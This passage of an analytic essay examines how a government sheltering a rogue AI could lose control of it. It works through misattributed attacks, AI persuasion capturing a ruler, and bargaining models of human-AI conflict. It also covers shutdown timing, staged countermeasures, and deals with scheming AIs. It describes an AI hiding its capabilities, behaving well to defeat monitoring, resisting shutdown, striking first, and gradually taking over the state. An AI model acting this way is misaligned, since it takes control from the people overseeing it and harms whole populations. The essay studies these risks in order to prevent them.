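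Sahoo and Shenk judge whether a path is independent by who controls it and what it relies on, and the same test works for sources of evidence. Reports from the interior and energy ministries are effectively one report if both ministries took their figures from the AI. A satellite image of heat from the data centres and a letter from a retired dispatcher are much more independent of each other. Results from secret checks of the AI's reports inside the host would also count as separate evidence if the checkers kept those results from the AI.

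### When an outsider blames the wrong party

Just after an attack, foreign governments may have to judge who is in control. Smith and colleagues describe how hard this was for the players in RAND's exercises, two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. In each session, ten or more players acted as senior American security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

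If China had carried out the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had carried it out, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

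Attributing an attack to the wrong party could be disastrous. Blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could start a war with the country whose help mattered most, while the AI went on spreading. If China had launched the attack itself, treating it as the AI's work could mean sharing defensive plans with the attacker. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, since players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

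The players asked for faster ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In the game, the answer arrived a week later because the organisers had written it into the script, but a real government might never get one. Research analysts outnumbered officials in three of the four sessions, so real ministers might reason differently. RAND Europe has since run exercises on AI crises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

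A sheltered AI would make blame even harder to assign. After an attack from the autocracy's territory, investigators might trace every command to the two data centres and still not know whether the ruler had ordered the attack. If foreign governments threatened a captured ruler, he could not comply, and they might drive away officials willing to help them. A ruler in full command would have every reason to say that the AI had acted alone, and if governments treated him as a captive, they would be excusing him and perhaps offering him aid.

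The AI might also answer to somebody else in the government. Sahoo and Shenk note that one faction can keep full control of AI agents after the lawful authority has lost it. If the air force chief could still stop the AI but the ruler could not, foreign governments would need to know which of them to contact.

### A ruler who agrees with everything

The hardest case is a ruler who sincerely agrees with all the AI's advice. He never gives an order the AI would resist, so no order fails. His officials see a confident leader with an excellent adviser, and they could be right, since good advice also produces agreement.

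An AI might well produce such agreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

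Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These were short conversations with members of the public, and a suspicious autocrat might be harder to persuade. But the autocracy's AI would have years to try and far more information about him.

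Neither a ruler's deference to the AI nor his contentment settles whether he has been captured. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, assess disempowerment by asking whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgments are authentic, and whether the resulting actions fit those values. They do not count deference in itself as disempowerment. A ruler who knows the risks and hands grid dispatch to a better dispatcher could pass all three tests. One who does so because the AI gave him false figures would fail the first, however pleased he was.

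The host's satisfaction with the AI is poor evidence either way of whether he has been captured. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated more favorably than average. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers did not know what people did afterwards. Claude was also not seeking power over anyone, whereas a rogue AI might be.

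Agreement from the ruler's court may be even weaker evidence. Niu retells a story about Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second emperor of China's Qin dynasty, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some said it was a horse, while others kept silent or said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted, and after that everyone feared him. An analyst could check whether anyone in the autocracy has contradicted the AI in front of the ruler and kept their job.

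Officials can test whether the ruler still agrees with the AI when conditions change, since they can't examine his values directly. They could give him the AI's case on one page, an opponent's case on another, and a week away from the AI to consider them. They could also tell him that a figure he relied on was false. If he changes his mind about some things and not others, his judgment is probably still his own. If he finds a new reason for the same conclusion every time, they have more reason to worry, though he may just be stubborn.

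*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests a further test. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a ruler who wants only what the AI was going to do anyway is not in control, even though he gets everything he wants. The test is whether events would have gone differently if he had wanted something else.

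Officials can test whether the host is still able to overrule the AI without persuading the ruler that it should. With his permission, they can run a drill that stops the AI's work in one region for a day, chosen by dice, whether or not anyone thinks stopping it is a good idea. If the stop works by an independent path, the host can still overrule the AI, even if the ruler doesn't want to. If the AI persuades him to cancel every drill, the function remains untested, and an analyst should treat it as exposed. The function should stay on the list even if the ruler no longer considers it indispensable, because the AI may have talked him out of it. The specification he signed in year one is a better guide to which functions are indispensable than his current opinion.

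Separating what the ruler believes from what the state can do also shows what would happen if he died. A sceptical successor could have the power cut on his first day if the AI had only persuaded the host, but the same order would have no effect if the host had been captured. By year three, the autocracy's next ruler could probably still have the breakers opened by hand, but he would need to reach an engineer without using the telephone.

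## Deciding when to act, and what can still be done

A host that knows how likely capture is must still decide when to act. Cutting the AI's power or taking work back from it harms the country at once, while an AI left alone goes on being useful, so there is always a case for waiting. The ruler might prefer a deal in which the AI keeps its data centres and promises to stay within today's limits. Whether he can rely on that promise depends largely on which side is getting stronger.

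### Promises that a stronger AI would break

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would usually have left both better off. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement, but one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. When power is shifting, the rising side cannot credibly promise to demand no more once it is stronger, so the declining side may attack early. Fearon stresses that the declining side may do this even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later.

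Suppose the host and the AI are dividing something worth 100 a year, and a fight would settle the division permanently but destroy a fifth of the value. The host has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight today, but only a 40 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth an average of 64 a year to the host (0.8 × 80). If the host waits, the AI could expect 48 a year from a fight (0.6 × 80), so it will insist on 48. That leaves the host 52, so the host does better to fight now. Both would do better still with a permanent split of 75 to the host and 25 to the AI, since the AI could expect only 16 from a fight today. The AI would promise to keep to that split, but next year it would have good reason to break the promise because it could then get 48.

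Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown. If both sides care mainly about the long run, the declining side prefers to fight when

shift × (1 − d) > d

Here d is the share of the value that fighting destroys, and the shift is the change in the chance of winning. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points, and in the example it is 40.

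If the host's chance of winning fell by only 10 points a year, a host that looked just one year ahead would never find a reason to fight. In the first year, fighting would yield 64 and accepting next year's terms would yield 76. In the fourth year, the figures would be 40 and 52. The host would end up with 52, an outcome it would have fought to avoid if the change had come all at once.

Even looking further ahead may not prevent this. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side slightly stronger. The states never fight, and one of them gives way little by little, each time indifferent between conceding and fighting. Bargaining can break down when a single concession causes a jump in power, as when a state hands over a mountain pass. For the autocracy, handing over a few more servers would be a small concession, while handing over control of the staff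 log-in system would be more like giving up the pass.

Finland faced a demand of this kind in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands near Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides ended up in a war that both had wanted to avoid.

### When the AI expects to lose ground

An AI that grows stronger every month has a good reason to keep the peace, so a quiet AI may be content or may be waiting until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that any rising state will keep the peace, although Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

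The AI becomes the declining side when the host starts training dispatchers or hunting for copies. It can then expect the ruler to switch it off once the dispatchers are ready. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the theory to conflict between people and AI, and concludes that the declining side might start a fight to stop the shift, or the rising side might start one because it expects an attack. The ruler can't easily solve this by negotiating for a better off switch, because accepting one makes the AI weaker.

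The advantage of a surprise attack makes the problem worse. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI and its host are dividing something worth 100, whoever attacks first wins it 70 per cent of the time, and fighting leaves each side 15 worse off. Each can then expect 55 from attacking first (70 − 15), so a peaceful division would have to give them at least 110 in total, which is more than there is to divide.

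A shutdown route that still works after the AI has struck could make a settlement possible. If it cut the AI's chance of winning with a first move to 55 per cent, the AI would need only 40 of the 100 to stay peaceful, and a split could again satisfy both sides. Fearon doubts that the fear of a first strike often causes wars by itself, but thinks it leaves less room for a settlement.

### Acting now or in a year

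A rogue AI counts as hostile if its aims would bring it into serious conflict with its host, and h is the probability that it is hostile. The figures below are a new example and do not describe the autocracy.

Taking control back from the AI costs 20 now and fails 10 per cent of the time. In a year it will cost 60 and fail 60 per cent of the time. A failed attempt against a hostile AI costs a further 200, and a year of the AI's service is worth 50. If the host will learn within the year whether the AI is hostile, and will act only if it is, then

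expected loss from acting now = 20 + (0.1 × 200) × h = 20 + 20h

expected loss from waiting = (60 + 0.6 × 200) × h − 50 = 180h − 50

Acting now and waiting are equally good when h, the chance that the AI is hostile, is about 44 per cent. Below that, waiting looks better, so a ruler who put the chance at one in three could wait without being careless.

The result depends heavily on the host learning the truth in time, and a hostile AI can prevent that by behaving well for twelve months. If the host learned nothing during the year and then had to act anyway, waiting would lose 10 + 120h, and the threshold would fall from 44 to 10 per cent. Officials should therefore say what they expect to learn, and how, before they choose to wait, and close monitoring is a poor answer if the AI helps carry it out.

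The host also should not simply wait until the AI reaches some level of ability. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do, whether or not it means any harm. If continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI and testers catch concealment 70 per cent of the time, hiding has an expected benefit of 30, so the AI gains from it whenever the burden of hiding is less than 30. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much the AI still depends on people for things such as labour, chips and power.

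### How one delay leads to the next

Suppose officials repeat this choice every year. Each time, they put the chance that the AI is hostile at 50 per cent and expect to learn the truth within twelve months, but the AI behaves well and they never find out. They also assume that acting next year will cost 10 more than acting now and be 10 percentage points more likely to fail.

| Review | Cost and failure rate now | Forecast for next year | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from waiting |
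|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 10% | 30, 20% | 30 | −15 (a gain) |
| Second | 60, 60% | 70, 70% | 120 | 55 |
| Third | 80, 80% | 90, 90% | 160 | 85 |
| Fourth | 100, 100% | | | |

Waiting looks better every time. By the fourth review every attempt to take control back fails, and the AI has captured the host.

Only the error in the first forecast changed a decision. With the correct figures, waiting would have lost 40 at the first review, so the host should have acted. At the second and third reviews, even perfect forecasts would have favoured waiting, because the losses from acting had already grown so large. An inquiry would find no reckless decision, only a somewhat too hopeful forecast made when the AI was popular and little seemed to be at stake.

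At the second review, officials could have noticed that the cost was twice their forecast. They are more likely to notice if they write down each forecast and compare it with the results of a shutdown drill. The ruler could also make the AI's authority over each service expire every year unless people with no stake in the AI renew it. Somebody would then have to argue for continuing, rather than for stopping as in the example.

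### Measures for each stage

The host's options depend on whether it still commands the AI, relies on it, or has been captured by it. The replacement times in the table are for the autocracy.

| Stage | Measure | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Limit the AI's tasks | Useful work goes undone | Officials grant one exception after another |
| Command | Keep human experts | Salaries for people who may look idle | The experts only watch the AI work and lose their skills |
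| Command | Use several suppliers | More chips, more staff, some weaker results | The models share a flaw or rely on the same altered data |
| Command | Rehearse outages | Hours of lost service and some risk of a real blackout | The ruler cancels the drills |
| Dependence | Rebuild the routes needed for a shutdown | Little money, but strict secrecy | The AI notices and moves first |
| Dependence | Take back the grid, region by region | About 300 days of training and some power cuts | The AI's own manuals leave out rare faults |
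| Dependence | Take back surveillance | About 90 days of poor intelligence | The engineers are still busy with the grid |
| Capture | Work through a faction the AI does not control | Possibly a coup or a civil war | The faction wants the AI for itself |
| Capture | Get help from abroad | State secrets, independence, perhaps air strikes | Copies survive, or foreign governments blame the wrong party |

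Some measures for the command stage come from research on a related problem. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a state, such as by making military systems secretly loyal to them. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised model does not end up in every weapon. A rogue AI poses a similar danger, except that it is secretly loyal to its own aims. The autocracy could keep the fugitive AI on foreign networks and use unrelated open-weight models for planning and surveillance. The fugitive AI should have no part in training or installing those models, because Forethought warns that a disloyal model can pass its loyalty on to systems it helps build.

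Forethought also wants several independent bodies to have access to powerful AI, or at least to oversee its use, and it wants no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. It would give strong hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Its countermeasures are meant for democracies. An autocrat would probably see shared access as a way of arming his rivals, but he could still share information without sharing command, for instance by sending the AI's logs directly to three ministries.

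Forethought's advice on contracts would help the autocracy less. It recommends purchasing terms that limit how officials may use AI, because a government cannot change a provider's terms by itself. A fugitive AI has no provider, so such terms could cover only a replacement rented from a company. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that they still help because many people seize power only when they have an easy opportunity. The same may be true of an AI. If it had to get past six safeguards, with a 10 per cent risk of discovery at each, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of staying hidden.

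A host that already depends on the AI should take back one service at a time, because the same few engineers have to do most of the work. The telephones, log-in system and door keys come first, since the host needs them for a shutdown and can replace them cheaply. But replacing them may also shift power the most, which gives the AI a strong reason to resist. The host should therefore prepare all three replacements in secret and switch to them on the same day. It can then take back the grid slowly and openly, in steps too small for the AI to risk a fight over. The plan is weakest at its last step, because the AI may expect to be deleted then.

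A fully captured government has nobody left who could restore its control. But an analyst may have concluded too early that a government is fully captured, or the AI may have overlooked someone who could still help, such as a provincial garrison or a telephone engineer. Beria's colleagues were able to remove him because they could call on an army he did not command. A faction trying to remove an AI would also need a way to run the power grid without it the next morning, or the public might demand the AI back.

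Foreign governments could refuse to sell chips, seize copies, cut cables or bomb the two data centres. Their pressure would work only if nearly all took part. Mohseni finds that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, no single supplier gains leverage over it. One state willing to sell chips could undo an embargo by all the others, and that state might want the AI for itself.

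### Striking a bargain

The host could also offer the AI a deal in return for its cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers such deals with AIs that hide their aims from their developer but are too weak to take over. The AI would admit its aims, stop sabotaging work and point out security holes. In return, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In the autocracy, the AI could offer to train dispatchers, reveal where its copies are or return control of the log-in system. The host could offer electricity, newer chips, time for the AI's own projects and a promise not to hand it over.

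The case for such offers is that an AI without them can only get what it wants by force. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." It also describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, sometimes with an offer of up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to a member of Anthropic's staff. The experiment is weak evidence about how a fugitive AI would respond, because the model was under its developer's control.

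The AI would have good reasons to doubt the host. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says that AIs are easy to mislead because people have so much control over them. An AI that reads the ministries' messages would be harder to fool about the ruler's plans, but the ruler might later change his mind or die. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a later change of intentions the "type shift" problem. They also write that a penalty for breaking a promise deters only if it exceeds the gain. An autocrat with no independent courts or press would struggle to create such a penalty for himself.

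The host has even less evidence to rely on. It can test a password the same day, but it can't confirm that the AI has revealed its last copy or will never try to take over. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that tools for reading a model's internal workings might one day make its commitments verifiable. Until then, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours exchanges that both sides can complete soon and neither can undo. Moving the log-in system to machines the AI cannot reach would protect the host far more than the AI's promise not to misuse the system. The two sides could also split a large exchange into ten equal parts and take turns delivering them, so that neither could gain more than about a tenth of the total by cheating.

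Rewarding the AI is harder to do safely. The AI will most trust a reward the host can't take back, such as a data centre in a neutral country, but that would also give it somewhere else to run. Electricity supplied inside the host country is safer for the host because the host can cut it off, but that also makes it worth less to the AI. A reward for each copy the AI reveals would give it a reason to make more copies. Transformer raises the same worry about paying models for evidence of their own scheming.

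Concessions also become harder to get as the AI needs the host less. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share of its output that it would lose without them, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict. If those shares are 60 and 10 per cent, the host can ask for up to 70 per cent of the resources. If the AI finds other data centres and both shares fall to 5 per cent, the host can ask for no more than 10 per cent. In year one, the autocracy could have made the training of human dispatchers a condition of running the AI. By year three, the AI might demand a data centre abroad in return for the same training.
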